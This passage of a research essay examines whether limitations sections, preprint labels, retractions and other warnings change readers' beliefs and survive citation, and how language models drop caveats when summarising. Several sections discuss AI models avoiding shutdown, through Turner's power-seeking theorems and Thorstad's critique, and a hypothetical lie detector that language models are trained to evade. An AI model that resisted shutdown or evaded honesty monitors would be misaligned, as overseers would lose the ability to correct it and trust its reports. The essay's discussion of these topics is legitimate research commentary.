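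How the problems on a list were chosen gives some indication of whether researchers would have worked on them without it. Amodei and colleagues wanted problems that were ready for experiments and relevant to the most advanced systems of the time, and other researchers were likely to notice such problems too. Soares and Fallenstein deliberately chose neglected problems that ordinary AI research might not solve, so their agenda would be a more plausible reason for later work on one of them, such as logical priors.

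The Erdős website provides better evidence that a list can direct work, because the problems were decades old and only their presentation had changed. They had been scattered across more than 1,000 papers before the website collected them. Jared Duker Lichtman, a mathematician at Stanford, told Quanta Magazine that AI labs realised a single public collection could serve as a benchmark. In May 2026, a Google DeepMind team announced that its system had solved nine of 353 open problems. The team had tried only problems already written in formal logic, so the format of an entry affected which problems got attention. But AI models were also improving rapidly, and the labs would probably have found other mathematics to test them on.

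Funding can steer research more strongly than a list alone. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, compiled Sharkey and colleagues' list for the funder Schmidt Sciences. In 2026, Schmidt Sciences invited proposals for interpretability research, offering $300,000 to $1 million, according to Tel Aviv University's *Request for Proposals*. The call is much narrower than the list. It concentrates on detecting and correcting deceptive behaviour in language models, whereas the list also includes predicting new abilities, making models more efficient and extracting scientific knowledge from them.

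A second call, from Schmidt Sciences, funds research on trustworthy AI, with grants that can reach $5 million or more per project. Schmidt Sciences bases the call on its own research agenda, and the first selection criterion is how well a proposal fits that agenda. Proposals don't have to match the agenda's questions word for word, and the funder prefers depth on a few questions to superficial coverage of many.

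A grant can pay for work that nobody would otherwise do, but applicants can also describe an existing project in the agenda's terms. Comparing the later work of successful applicants with that of applicants who narrowly missed out would help distinguish these cases.

### Can a list settle a field's framing too early?

A popular list can lead researchers to keep using its categories where they don't fit. *Evolutionary Computation and AI Safety* (2019) applies all five headings from *Concrete Problems* (2016) to programs that improve through simulated evolution. Under the first heading, it notes that side effects are often "impossible by definition", because the simulated robot can't damage anything important. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) still uses the 2016 categories to explain accidents. Amodei and colleagues had intended a narrower list, leaving out privacy, security, fairness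 and economic effects to concentrate on accidents. They also said that the kinds of system they discussed weren't the only ones possible.

But the borrowed heading was useful to the evolution researchers because it led them to consider what would happen once evolved robots left the simulator and worked around people, where the problem would be unavoidable. Later authors can also change the categories. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* mentions a 2022 survey that adds monitoring and AI's wider effects on society.

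Lists also help newcomers start contributing. Wouter van Doorn, who works in customer service support and almost completed a master's degree in mathematics, posted progress on one of Bloom's problems in November 2025. Terence Tao, perhaps the best-known living mathematician, thought he had found a flaw, but van Doorn convinced him that the argument was right. Van Doorn says the collaboration wouldn't have happened without the website and its comments section. Amodei and colleagues' toy environment with vases similarly gave AI researchers a modest place to start.

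Making problems accessible also brings in people who can't judge their own answers. Bloom says people now post AI-generated papers of 100 to 200 pages claiming to solve problems, and that "no human has read it, and no human is going to read it."

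## Does a stated limitation change what readers believe?

In the closest direct test, adding a limitations section to an abstract made almost no difference to how much readers believed the results. The readers were doctors who also published research. Such tests matter in medicine because doctors sometimes make decisions after reading only the abstract. Other experimenters have reworded the claim itself or explained to the public what a preprint is, and some of those changes had a larger effect.

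### Two sentences of limitations

*Impact of adding a limitations section to abstracts of systematic reviews* (Yavchitz, Ravaud and colleagues, 2014) used 30 abstracts of systematic reviews, which gather and assess the existing studies of a treatment. All 30 reviews favoured the treatment. The researchers made two versions of each abstract, one with a limitations section of at most two sentences just before the conclusion, and one without. They replaced the treatments' names with labels such as "intervention A" and hid the authors and the journal.

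The added sections were typically 27 words long and listed two problems, most often a risk of bias in the underlying studies. In a review comparing two cancer treatments, the section stated that the studies were small and of limited quality, none was blinded, and two had closed early.

The team invited 4,807 clinical trial authors by email, and 300 practising clinicians took part. Each read one abstract and answered five questions on a scale from 0 to 10. The last column shows how much lower the average was with the section, so a negative number means it was higher. Because of rounding, the differences don't always match the averages exactly.

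| How confident were readers ... | Without limitations | With limitations | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| in the results? | 4.6 | 4.4 | 0.2 (−0.4 to 0.7) |
| in the validity of the conclusion? | 4.1 | 4.0 | 0.07 (−0.5 to 0.6) |
| that the treatment could benefit patients? | 4.4 | 4.3 | 0.1 (−0.4 to 0.7) |
| that the results could influence their practice? | 3.8 | 3.8 | −0.08 (−0.6 to 0.5) |
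| that the review was rigorous? | 4.1 | 4.4 | −0.4 (−1.0 to 0.2) |

None of the differences is statistically significant. Yavchitz and colleagues had recruited enough people for a 90 percent chance of detecting a one-point drop on the first question, which was the main one. The interval makes a drop that large unlikely, but a half-point drop would still fit the data. If the true effect is 0.2 points, a trial would need about 3,000 readers in each group to have the same chance of detecting it.

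There was also little confidence for a warning to reduce. Without one, these readers rated their confidence in the results at 4.6 out of 10, although Yavchitz and colleagues considered the reviews to be of good quality. About half the readers had written a systematic review themselves, and they probably already expected small studies and unpublished results. In the cancer example, both versions of the abstract stated that the review covered only 286 patients in four trials, so the warning about small samples added no information, but the early closure of two trials was new. The trial can't show whether limitations that are new to readers have more effect, because most of the added sections mentioned several problems together.

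The conclusions were the same in both versions. Readers of the cancer abstract learned about the weak studies and then read that the treatment "significantly increases" the chance of a response. This is realistic, since most of the biomedical authors in ter Riet and colleagues' sample also acknowledged a limitation without tempering their conclusions. But the trial tested only the effect of adding a warning while leaving the claim unchanged, and readers might respond differently if the author also weakened the claim.

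### Rewriting the claim

Isabelle Boutron, who worked on the limitations trial, also helped test the effect of changing the claim itself. In *Impact of Spin in the Abstracts of Articles Reporting Results* (2014), she and her colleagues chose abstracts of cancer trials that had found no significant benefit on the main outcome. The conclusions of these abstracts contained *spin*, writing that makes a treatment look better than the results show. The researchers rewrote the abstracts without the spin and gave 300 clinicians one version or the other.

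Clinicians rated the treatment's benefit at 3.6 out of 10 when the abstract contained spin and 2.9 when it didn't, according to The ASCO Post's *Abstract 'Spin' Affects Interpretation of Trial Outcome*. The difference was 0.71 points, with a 95 percent interval from 0.07 to 1.35. On a nearly identical question, the limitations section had made a difference of only 0.1. These results don't establish that rewriting a claim affects readers more than adding a warning does, because the gap between the two effects is about 0.6 points, with a margin of error of about 0.8, and could be due to chance.

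Shinohara, Aoki and colleagues (2017), in *Influence of overstated abstract conclusions on clinicians*, point out that Boutron's team had changed every section of the abstracts, including which results they reported. To test the effect of the conclusion alone, Shinohara's team gave 567 primary care doctors in Japan one of five abstracts, mostly about mental illness. Half the doctors saw the original, overstated conclusion and half saw a plain one, such as a statement that the treatment was no better than the alternative. Both versions included the full results for the main outcome, which the researchers added where the original abstract had left them out.

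The plain conclusion didn't make doctors think less of the treatment. Those who read it rated the treatment's benefit at 4.18, compared with 4.10 from those who read the overstated conclusion. But doctors who read the overstated conclusion noticed the overstatement, and rated the conclusion's validity at 3.88, compared with 4.84 for the plain one. More than 60 percent of the doctors said they had relied mainly on the results section, and about 15 percent on the conclusion.

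So the doctors seem to have discounted an exaggerated conclusion when they could check it against the numbers. In the cancer abstracts with spin, some of those numbers were missing or incomplete, which may be why spin had more effect there. The question about benefit is an imprecise measure, though, because a treatment that is no better than the standard one can still help patients, and one of the Japanese abstracts described the alternative as the standard treatment.

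The largest effects came from readers with much less research experience. Boutron, Haneef and colleagues (2019), in *Three randomized controlled trials evaluating the impact of “spin” in health news*, asked 900 people, almost all of them patients, to read one of 30 news stories about a drug. Half saw the original story. The other half saw a version without the spin and with added cautions. The second version lowered the rated chance that the drug would help patients by:

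- 1.7 points (from 7.5 to 5.8) for laboratory and animal research
- 1.8 points (from 7.6 to 5.8) for early human trials
- 2.3 points (from 7.2 to 4.9) for later, randomised trials

The cautions were unusually informative. Readers of a story about a drug tested only on animals or cells learned that fewer than 1 percent of such drugs are approved for patients. That gives them a starting estimate of the drug's chances, whereas "more research is needed" applies to almost any study. But the researchers also rewrote every headline and, in 18 stories, changed or cut expert comments, so it isn't clear how much the cautions contributed. The patients also started out much more optimistic than the clinicians, so their optimism had more room to drop.

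### A label that needs explaining

Some status marks are only a word or two long, and readers have to know what the words mean. The best-studied example is "preprint". Wingen, Berkessel and Dohle (2022), in *Caution, Preprint!*, showed non-scientists five findings from psychology and the social sciences, described as either preprints or peer-reviewed articles. All five had appeared in *Nature* or *Science*. In Germany, 204 people gave the preprints an average credibility of 4.09 on a scale from 1 to 7, and the articles 4.24. The averages for 466 Americans were 4.58 and 4.73. Neither difference was significant.

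The team then told readers that other scientists normally check the quality of a study before a journal publishes it, and that nobody had yet done so for these preprints. The difference grew to about half a point among 113 German students, and was about 0.3 points among Americans who read a shorter explanation. Adding only that preprints "are not peer reviewed" lowered credibility by 0.23 points, an effect the team couldn't distinguish from that of the full explanation. It made no clear difference whether the explanation seemed to come from the preprint's authors or from someone else.

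Unlike readers of an ordinary warning, the American participants had to answer questions about even the short explanation, and the researchers excluded anyone who failed twice. Of the 1,051 people recruited, 739 passed. Wingen and colleagues also ran an earlier study that found no effect, but they left it out of the main paper because many of its participants seemed not to be paying attention. These exclusions were reasonable for studying whether people can understand a warning, but an author who wants to know how many readers will respond to one also has to count the inattentive ones.

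Explanations were less successful in an experiment described by the University of Georgia, where labelling research in a news story as a preprint made no apparent difference, even with a brief definition. When the researchers asked participants what the word meant, 75 percent showed that they didn't really understand it. In *Public understanding of preprints*, an analysis of more than 1,700 definitions written by US citizens and students, only about one in five matched what scholars mean by the word.

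Absolutely Maybe, a blog hosted by the publisher PLOS, notes that one common mistake was to think a preprint was "complete and credible", apparently because people imagined a journal article about to appear in print. For these readers, the label would make a finding seem more reliable than it would with no label.

The table puts the experiments on a common scale. An effect of 1 means the change lowered average belief by one standard deviation, a measure of how much individual readers' ratings vary.

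| Experiment | Readers | Change | Effect on belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yavchitz and colleagues | 300 clinicians who publish research | Added two sentences of limitations | 0.08 |
| *Impact of Spin in the Abstracts of Articles Reporting Results* | 300 clinicians involved in research | Removed spin throughout the abstract | About 0.25 |
| Shinohara and colleagues | 567 primary care doctors | Removed overstatement from the conclusion | None (0.03 in the other direction) |
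| Boutron and colleagues | 900 patients and carers | Removed spin from news stories and added cautions | 0.7 to 0.9 |
| Wingen and colleagues, label alone | 670 non-scientists | Called the findings preprints | 0.14 to 0.18 |
| Wingen and colleagues, label and explanation | 113 students and a larger group of online workers | Explained that nobody had reviewed them | 0.25 to 0.70 |

### Does candour make a claim more convincing?

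Ezra Klein objected to epistemic-status headers on the grounds that admitting doubt might make readers trust an author more and then accept the claim. The three experiments on abstracts did not measure trust in the author, but they all measured readers' opinions of the work as well as whether readers thought the treatment helped. Readers rated the more candid versions higher for quality. Removing spin raised the rated rigour of the cancer trials by about 0.6 points, and removing overstatement raised the rated validity of the conclusion by almost one point. The limitations section raised rated rigour by 0.4 points, though that could be chance.

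Belief in the treatment fell when Boutron's team removed the spin and hardly changed in the other two trials, so it didn't rise with these ratings. This is some evidence against Klein's fear, at least for doctors reading an anonymous abstract. Blog readers who follow one author for years may behave differently, because they can become attached to the author.

People can also notice that a researcher is being careful without changing their minds about the finding. In *Caveats in science-based news stories communicate caution without lowering interest*, Bott, Bratton and colleagues (2019) added caveats to news reports, such as a sentence calling for further research. Readers judged these reports more cautious but just as interesting and easy to follow. That should reassure authors who worry that caveats put readers off. But judging how cautious a report sounds is different from judging how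 likely its finding is to be true.

### Experts are harsher, with or without a warning

Research experience seems to make readers more sceptical of both overstated and plain conclusions. In *Physician characteristics associated with proper assessment of overstated conclusions in research abstracts*, Tsujimoto, Aoki and colleagues (2019) returned to the data on the Japanese doctors and compared those who had led a clinical study with those who had not. Of those who had, 67 percent rated an overstated conclusion below 5 out of 10 for validity, compared with 49 percent of the others. For plain conclusions, the figures were 50 percent and 40 percent.

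Overstatement raised the share of low ratings by 17 percentage points among doctors with research experience and by nine among the rest. The first group was clearly harsher overall, but the samples are too small to show that it was better at telling the two kinds of conclusion apart.

In the limitations trial, 67 percent of the readers who saw no limitations section had, by chance, training in clinical epidemiology, the study of how to do and judge medical research, compared with 51 percent of those who saw one. If that training makes readers more sceptical, the imbalance would have lowered the scores from the group without the section and made the section's effect look smaller than it was.

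Expertise can also help readers use a warning. Wingen and colleagues found that their explanation lowered credibility more among people who said they were familiar with scientific publishing, while general education made no clear difference. This fits with the doubts of Yavchitz and colleagues' experts if a warning works only when readers understand it and don't already know what it says. Someone who has never heard of peer review may not know what to do with a sentence about it, while a researcher who has written several reviews understands a warning about small trials but has already allowed for the problem.

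### What about machine-learning researchers?

The readers in these experiments were clinicians, patients, students and members of the public. None were machine-learning or alignment researchers, so applying the results to them involves some guesswork.

Many machine-learning researchers resemble the clinicians in the limitations trial. They already know that most papers test only a few models and that a new method may fail elsewhere, so a sentence saying so is unlikely to change their opinion. The lie-detector team's statement that it tested two small models would probably have little effect, because readers can see that in the results. But they couldn't guess that the detector catches almost no lies once developers train a model to evade it. If readers respond mainly to new information, this is the limitation to put in the abstract.

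It is less clear where a warning should go, because none of these experiments tested the same warning in different places. Readers are likely to see one in the abstract. metaresearch.nl's *A Brief Overview of Spin* cites a 2024 study in which 98.6 percent of health researchers said they read the abstract first. But Yavchitz and colleagues put their warning there, right before the conclusion, and it had very little effect. The Japanese doctors relied mainly on the results, which suggests putting the limitation in the same sentence as the number it affects. For example, "The detector flags 90 percent of lies, but almost none after training to evade it" would be hard to mistake for an unqualified claim of 90 percent.

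Researchers may also care more about whether someone else has checked a result than about the authors' own doubts. Soderberg, Errington and Nosek (2020), in *Credibility of preprints*, surveyed 3,759 researchers from many disciplines about what helps them judge a preprint. Respondents rated independent verification of the authors' claims as highly important, and information about the authors as less important. A note that nobody has yet replicated the result would give them information they say they want. However, their survey answers may not reflect how they actually read.

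Even a large change in belief might not affect what people build. *'Spin' in published biomedical literature*, a systematic review, found that only two of 35 reports on spin examined its effect on readers, and only one of those examined actual decisions. The clinicians in the limitations trial predicted whether the results could influence their practice, but they couldn't prescribe the treatment, which was identified only as "intervention A". A trial could ask machine-learning researchers to make a more concrete choice. After reading about the lie detector, with or without the warning about evasion, they would decide how to divide a month between repeating the test, trying to evade the detector, and building something that depends on it.

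## Does a warning survive when the work is cited?

In *Laboratory Life*, their study of a neuroendocrinology laboratory, Bruno Latour and Steve Woolgar described how a claim can lose its warnings as it passes from paper to paper. The claim starts out with qualifiers, such as who proposed it and how sure they were. Other researchers drop these as they repeat it, until somebody states it as plain fact. TU Delft's *Latour/Woolgar*, a course summary, adds that no trace of the tentative version then remains.

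The lie-detector paper could lose its warning in three citations. Suppose that, according to its abstract, the detector flagged 90 percent of the lies that two small models told about trivia, but almost none after the models were trained to evade it.

1. The first team to cite it writes, "A detector flagged 90 percent of the lies that two small models told about trivia."
2. A second team cites both papers and writes, "Detectors can flag 90 percent of a model's lies."
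3. A third team has read only the second team's paper. It cites that paper and writes, "A model's internal activity reveals when it is lying, so monitoring will keep it honest."

The first sentence is accurate but omits the known failure. The second team also omits the scope, perhaps to save space. The third team has seen neither warning, so it can't decide whether to heed them.

Dropping a qualifier can also be correct. If several groups had since tested the detector on large models and medical questions, the old statement about its scope would mislead people. It is a mistake for researchers to drop the qualifier only because the claim has become familiar.

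### Warnings in the original paper

A short letter from 1980 documented opioid use among hospital inpatients. Other publications had cited it more than 600 times by 2017, often as evidence that opioid prescriptions were safe in general, and fewer than 20 percent of them acknowledged the hospital setting. *The Noisy Path from Source to Citation* (Chen, Teplitskiy and Jurgens, 2025) uses the letter to show how much harm can result when citations leave out a finding's scope, because these citations helped create the belief that the risk of addiction was low, which contributed to the opioid epidemic.

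They also tried to measure how faithfully researchers cite each other in general. Their software collected about 13 million sentences that report a finding from one earlier paper, and paired each with the most similar sentence about results or conclusions in that paper. A language model scored each pair from 1 (completely different claims) to 5 (the same claim). Most scores were around 3.5. Authors were more faithful when they cited their own work, recent work, work in their own field and papers that were free to read.

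Chen and colleagues looked for chains like the one above by comparing about 50,000 pairs of papers that cited the same claim. One paper in each pair also cited an intermediary, a paper that had already cited the claim. Papers that cited an intermediary scored 0.06 points lower for faithfulness on a five-point scale, and they tended to be less faithful when the intermediary was less faithful. This "telephone effect" is tiny, and authors who cited an intermediary may also have differed in other ways, since the researchers matched the papers only by year and field.

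The score can miss the omission that matters most to someone building on a paper. If the lie-detector team reports the 90 percent in one sentence and the evasion failure in another, a citation that repeats only the first sentence will match it almost perfectly. Human readers can catch such omissions. In a study that Chen and colleagues cite, researchers checked 3,347 citing claims in leading psychology journals and judged that about 19 percent left out crucial nuances or misrepresented the original.

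Sometimes the original claim has no qualifier for a citation to drop. *RIGOURATE* (2026), a study of exaggeration in scientific papers, found tentative or conditional wording in fewer than 5 percent of claims. Claims that were more exaggerated also contained more words such as "guaranteed" and "completely". A citation that accurately repeats an unqualified claim will pass on no warning, even if the paper's limitations section contains one.

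Researchers sometimes hedge when they cite findings. Small (2018), in *Characterizing highly cited method and non-method papers using citation contexts*, studied the sentences in which researchers cite the 1,000 most-cited biomedical papers. Words about usefulness were the best sign that the cited paper described a method, while hedging words helped to identify the other papers. Hedges may therefore be less common in machine learning citations, many of which are to methods. An author who writes "we trained it with ghost grads" is reporting what they did, and has no obvious place to add a hedge.

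Biomedical authors also hedge less when citing highly cited papers. Latour and Woolgar's account would predict this, but well-supported findings may simply attract more citations and need fewer hedges. Separating these explanations requires comparing each citation with the original claim, not just counting hedges. A citing author can also add a hedge that the original lacked.

### Leaving out the doubters

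Authors can make a claim look more certain without rewording it, by citing only the papers that support it. Steven Greenberg showed this in 2009 by mapping the citations behind one biomedical belief. *Pulmonary Metastasectomy for Colorectal Cancer* quotes his explanation that authors neglected papers that weakened the belief, papers with no data on it spread it further, and some turned hypothesis into fact "through citation alone".

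The surgeons and researchers who quote him found the same pattern in their own field. They mapped 51 follow-up studies of an operation to remove bowel cancer that has spread to the lungs, along with other studies cited in those 51. An article questioning whether the operation works received only two citations in the network. This group is critical of the evidence and calls the other side "believers", but anyone can check its citation count.

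Research on bisphenol A, a chemical used in plastics, shows a similar imbalance. According to *Selective citation in scientific literature*, publications that concluded it harms human health were 1.5 times as likely to be cited as those that didn't. The findings of harm could still be right, but someone who learned about the chemical from other papers' introductions would see fewer reasons for doubt than the literature contains.

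A recent paper, *Widely cited global irrigation statistics lack empirical support*, uses Greenberg's approach on a larger scale to trace citations backwards for two sets of claims, one about food and one about water. The food network contains 764 documents going back to 1966, and the water network contains 2,926 going back to 1977. Some trails end at a document that states the figure without citing a source, and others at one that doesn't contain the claim. In these cases, there may never have been a measurement to attach a warning to.

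### After a retraction

A retraction is the strongest warning a journal can attach to a paper, so one would expect researchers to pass it on if they pass on any warning. *Continued use of retracted papers* (Hsiao and Schneider, 2022) examined 13,252 passages that cited retracted biomedical papers. It included only passages published after the calendar year of the retraction, which gave most citing authors time to find out.

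Hsiao and Schneider counted only 722 of the passages, or 5.4 percent, as acknowledging the retraction. They searched for words such as "retract" and "withdrawn" in the citing sentence and the five sentences on either side, looked for citations of the retraction notice, and read every match. Their method was fairly generous, because if an article mentioned the retraction once, they counted every reference to the retracted paper in that article.

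Earlier studies that they summarise found much higher rates for some notorious papers:

| Retracted work | Citations studied | Share mentioning the retraction |
|---|---|---|
| Biomedical papers in general | 13,252 passages | 5.4% |
| 20 papers by Scott Reuben | 267 | 25.8% |
| Two papers on Covid-19 | 200 | 47.5% |
| Andrew Wakefield's paper linking the MMR vaccine to autism, 2011 to 2018 | 502 | 71.7% |

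Publicity probably explains much of the difference. Most people who write about vaccines know what happened to Wakefield's paper, even if they have never seen the retraction notice. But many of them cite the paper because it was retracted, for example as a case of bad science, so they could hardly leave the retraction out.

A claim from a retracted paper can also spread without a citation to that paper. Hsiao and Schneider describe a study of one retracted paper that found 161 later citations of articles describing its methods or results. In 23 of these, the authors relied on information from the retracted paper without citing it directly, so a search for citations of that paper would miss them.

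The essay *Does Science Self-Correct?* reviews evidence that citations to a paper fall quickly after it is retracted. Researchers also cite other papers on similar topics less, especially when the retraction casts doubt on the retracted paper's findings.

*Citations of microRNA Biomarker Articles That Were Retracted* reports that, of 792 retracted articles with citations, 621 were cited at least once after retraction, and 238 were cited more after retraction than before. These totals are hard to interpret because an article retracted a year after publication has had little time to be cited beforehand. Without similar unretracted articles for comparison, they can't show that retraction made no difference.

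### After a failed replication

When researchers repeat a study and don't get the same result, the original stays in the literature without a retraction notice. In *Is Psychological Science Self-Correcting?*, von Hippel (2022) followed 98 psychology articles from 2008 whose replications appeared in 2015. A failed replication reduced later citations by only 5 to 9 percent compared with a successful one, a difference that could be due to chance. Fewer than 3 percent of the articles that cited the originals also cited the replication.

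*The Effect of Replications on Citation Patterns* similarly found little evidence that citations changed after 95 replications. The larger *Failing to replicate predicts citation declines in psychology* (2023) found that citations of 228 papers that had failed to replicate fell by an average of 14 percent. The decline grew over time, so studies done soon after the replications could easily have missed it.

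In *Citation patterns following a strongly contradictory replication result*, Hardwicke, Szűcs and colleagues (2021) examined how later articles cited four findings that large multi-laboratory projects had strongly contradicted. Most articles citing the original studies did not cite the replication. Among those that did but still cited the original favourably, about half explicitly defended the original.

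Such a defence is a reasonable response to a replication, because the author has told readers about the contrary result and they can judge the defence for themselves. Readers can't do this when an author cites the original favourably and omits the replication, whether or not the author knew about it.

### A theorem its author warns against

Alexander Turner, then at Oregon State University, later warned alignment researchers about his own work on power-seeking AI. He didn't retract the work and still thinks its mathematics is right, but he now thinks it tells people almost nothing about alignment.

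The work tries to explain why agents with very different goals might all avoid shutdown. In a small example from Turner's post *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, an agent can eat candy now, which ends the game, or wait and then choose between chocolate and a hug. Each ending has a random reward between 0 and 1, and the agent cares almost entirely about the ending. The three endings are equally likely to have the highest reward, and two of them require waiting, so waiting is best for two-thirds of the possible reward functions.

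Suppose shutdown is one of 1,000 possible endings. It has the highest reward under only one reward function in 1,000, so nearly all of them favour avoiding it. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (2021), Turner and his colleagues proved more generally that "most" reward functions favour keeping options open, where "most" means most ways of shuffling the rewards among the possible states.

The paper's conclusion warned that learned policies are rarely optimal and that the results didn't prove that superintelligent agents would seek power. An early version had claimed to prove that farsighted agents usually acquire resources, but the published paper presented this only as a conjecture. One critic on the forums still worried that the title would lead people to cite the paper as formal proof of a central alignment argument.

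In May 2023, Turner added a stronger warning at the top of the post. He called the post beautiful, correct in its narrow technical claims and "practically irrelevant to alignment". He objected that the theorems describe agents that get as much reward as possible, whereas in training, reward is a signal that changes the network. The resulting network needn't pursue reward at all. Counting the reward functions that favour avoiding shutdown therefore doesn't show what a trained system will do.

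This warning is about scope. Turner tells anyone building on the work to read another of his posts first, and points them to a follow-up paper that treats reward more realistically. That paper, Turner and Tadepalli's *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, had already acknowledged in its abstract that trained agents need not be "even approximately reward-optimal".

People who find the theorems through the published paper are less likely to see any of this. Turner has added disclaimers to the preprint of *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*, but its abstract on arXiv contains no warning. There, agents pursue "their objectives" rather than "the objectives we specify for them", the phrase used in the conference abstract. The change fits Turner's new view that a reward function doesn't specify an agent's goals, but readers wouldn't recognise it as a warning.

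The theorems are still used as a leading formal argument. David Thorstad devotes much of *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) to the 2021 paper, which he calls "one of the most recent and detailed power-seeking theorems on offer". He notes that many such arguments assume that AI systems have goals and optimize them, and that this "may not be obvious". This point is close to Turner's objection, but Thorstad cites the philosopher Adam Bales for it and sets it aside.

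He raises three objections of his own. The first is that avoiding shutdown is different from seeking enough power to disempower humanity. The second replaces the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave. If Dreamland has enough states, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there, so designers could make agents safe by giving them access to it. But if a sophisticated agent would see that all those states are much the same, the number of states is not a good guide to its behaviour.

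The third objection is closest to Turner's. An agent that values shutdown will shut down, even if most ways of shuffling its values would produce an agent that doesn't. Thorstad argues that we can learn little from the shuffled versions about the agent someone built.

So a critic can reach a similar conclusion without relying on the author's warning. Thorstad's paper is still useful to people who cite the theorem as proof, because he shows what else they would need to assume. But a researcher planning to extend the 2021 model would benefit more from learning early that Turner had moved away from it. One critical paper can't show how often that happens, and some participants in forum discussions of the theorems do mention Turner's remarks.

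### What a count of mentions misses

Most of these studies count what researchers write, so they miss researchers who respond to a warning by not citing the paper. Suppose 100 authors would have cited a paper if its journal hadn't retracted it. Sixty hear about the retraction and leave the paper out. Of the other 40, two cite it and mention the retraction, and 38 cite it without comment. A study of citations would report that 5 percent of the citations acknowledged the warning, although 62 of the 100 authors had acted on it.

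The real proportions are unknown. Citation totals help a little, since they should fall when people drop a paper, but they also fall as papers age. Von Hippel's comparison with successful replications helps to allow for the effect of age.

Acknowledging a retraction doesn't prove that it changed the later work. In Hsiao and Schneider's sample, 453 of the 722 acknowledgements came from authors who cited the retracted paper as related work. One wrote that other evidence supported the finding despite the retraction. That may well be true, and a citation may not concern the faulty part of a paper. Someone writing a systematic review may have to cite a retracted trial to explain why they excluded it.

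Applying the 5.4 percent figure to limitations sections would also be a mistake. A retraction is more serious than a limitation, so authors have more reason to mention it, but many of them have read the paper and saved a copy before it is retracted. A limitation is in the paper when they first read it. The opioid letter shows that authors can still leave a limitation out when they cite the work, though that figure too comes from a notorious case.

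### Putting the mark on the record

Publishers can attach a warning to the paper's own page in case citing authors don't repeat it. Under international guidelines from 2019, every online version of a retracted paper should link to the retraction notice, but compliance is uneven. In one study that Hsiao and Schneider cite, publishers had labelled 132 of 150 retracted PDFs and linked to the notice from 109 of 148 papers on their websites. PubMed, the main index of biomedical research, labelled all 150, while another database, EBSCO CINAHL, labelled none.

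Computer science has similar gaps. *An analysis of retracted papers in Computer Science* checked a sample of 120 retracted papers and found that 98 had a clear label on at least one public version. Some of those 98 may also have had copies online without a clear label, a particular risk in a field where authors post papers on preprint servers and personal websites.

Labels don't seem to be enough on their own. Bar-Ilan and Halevi (2017), in *Post retraction citations in context*, read 238 documents that cited retracted articles and found that the vast majority cited them positively, even though the publisher's website displayed a clear notice. All the papers in Hsiao and Schneider's study were in PubMed, which labels retractions well, yet almost 95 percent of the later citing passages didn't mention the retraction. An author may have downloaded the paper years earlier, or copied the reference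 from someone else's list, and never seen the label.

An alert in authors' reference management software could reach some of these people. Zotero, a popular reference manager, announced notifications about retracted items in 2019, according to a reference list published by the Association for Psychological Science. Such alerts seem more promising than a label on a website because the author doesn't have to visit the paper again. A fair test would turn the alerts on for some users and off for others, then compare the papers they later publish.

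Such systems handle retractions, but most status marks that concern machine-learning researchers are milder. No journal would retract Turner's theorems, because they are correct. He could add a warning to his post himself, as Anthropic did with its notes on ghost grads. An author who has changed their mind about a paper in a conference's proceedings usually has no equally simple way to tell readers.

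arXiv gives authors more room. They can post a new version with a warning in the abstract, or withdraw the paper and explain why, and earlier versions stay available. People who follow an ordinary link see the newest version, but someone who saved an old PDF doesn't. Versions can also cause confusion of their own. The forum critic who worried about the title of Turner's paper had carefully read the copy on arXiv, and Turner then apologised for having discussed a much broader version that he hadn't yet posted.

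Turner later dealt with a similar problem in his post. In a note from July 2021, he explains that the theorems no longer need one of the assumptions in the text, and that the post refers to version 6 of the paper. Citing authors could likewise give the version number of any preprint they rely on, so that readers can check whether its author has added a warning since.

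## What happens to warnings when language models read and write the papers?

A language model's summary of a paper can omit the paper's warnings, just as a citation can, and a researcher who asks for the summary may never open the paper. Models have also begun to write limitations sections and whole papers, so readers may encounter warnings, or confident claims without warnings, that no person wrote.

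### Broader claims in the summary

In *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) tested ten models, including ChatGPT-4o, ChatGPT-4.5, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek and LLaMA 3.3 70B. They compared 4,900 of the models' summaries with the original scientific texts, looking for conclusions broader than those in the originals. A summary of the lie-detector paper that reported only "detects 90 percent of lies" would be too broad in this way.

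Most of the models broadened the conclusions even when the prompt asked for accuracy. DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 70B did so in 26 to 73 percent of cases. A general request for accuracy doesn't specify which details to keep. Asking which models and languages the authors tested and where the method failed might work better, but that is a guess. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest testing models for this fault and lowering the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses words.

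The models in the study are now out of date, so nobody should quote these rates for current ones. Newer models in the study tended to do worse than older ones, so readers should not assume the problem has gone away. But the trend may not have continued, because developers can train a model to avoid a fault once someone has measured it. Researchers can roughly test a current model by asking it to summarise a few papers they know well and checking which warnings are missing.

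People also drop qualifiers when they cite papers, but studies of citations measure something different from studies of models, so they don't show whether models are worse. But if thousands of readers use the same model and it tends to overgeneralise, they will tend to get a claim wrong in the same direction.

Retractions are a separate problem, because the warning usually isn't in the text of the paper. Retraction Watch (2025), a site that tracks withdrawn research, highlighted a study that found AI unreliable at identifying retracted papers. A model may miss a retraction if it learned about the paper before it was retracted, or from a copy without a label. In biomedicine, looking the paper up in PubMed, which labels retractions well, is a better check than relying on the model's memory.

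### Limitations written by a model

Faizullah and colleagues examined 60 limitations sections by hand as part of an early attempt to generate such sections automatically. They collected 4,068 papers from language-processing conferences and trained models to generate each paper's limitations from the rest of its text. Models designed for summarising did badly, often just copying sentences from the paper.

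In one of Faizullah and colleagues' examples, a better model, Llama 2, generated limitations for a paper that introduced a set of exam questions in physics, chemistry and mathematics. The paper itself warned about data leakage and about the narrow range of subjects and difficulty. Llama 2's version also included the narrow range of subjects, and added that the questions had no adversarial examples (ones designed to trip a model up), but it didn't mention data leakage. Someone planning to use the questions to compare models would need that warning most, since a model that has memorised the answers would get a high score.

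*Multi-Agent LLMs for Generating Research Limitations*, from January 2026, divides the task among several "agents", which are copies of the same language model with different instructions. Al Azher and colleagues designed it because a single prompt tends to produce vague complaints or repeat what the authors have already admitted. Four agents look for limitations:

| Agent | Task | Label in the final list |
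|---|---|---|
| Extractor | Find limitations that the authors state anywhere in the paper | Author-stated |
| Analyzer | Infer weaknesses that the authors don't mention, such as too small a sample | Inferred |
| Reviewer | Raise objections that a peer reviewer might raise | Peer-review-derived |
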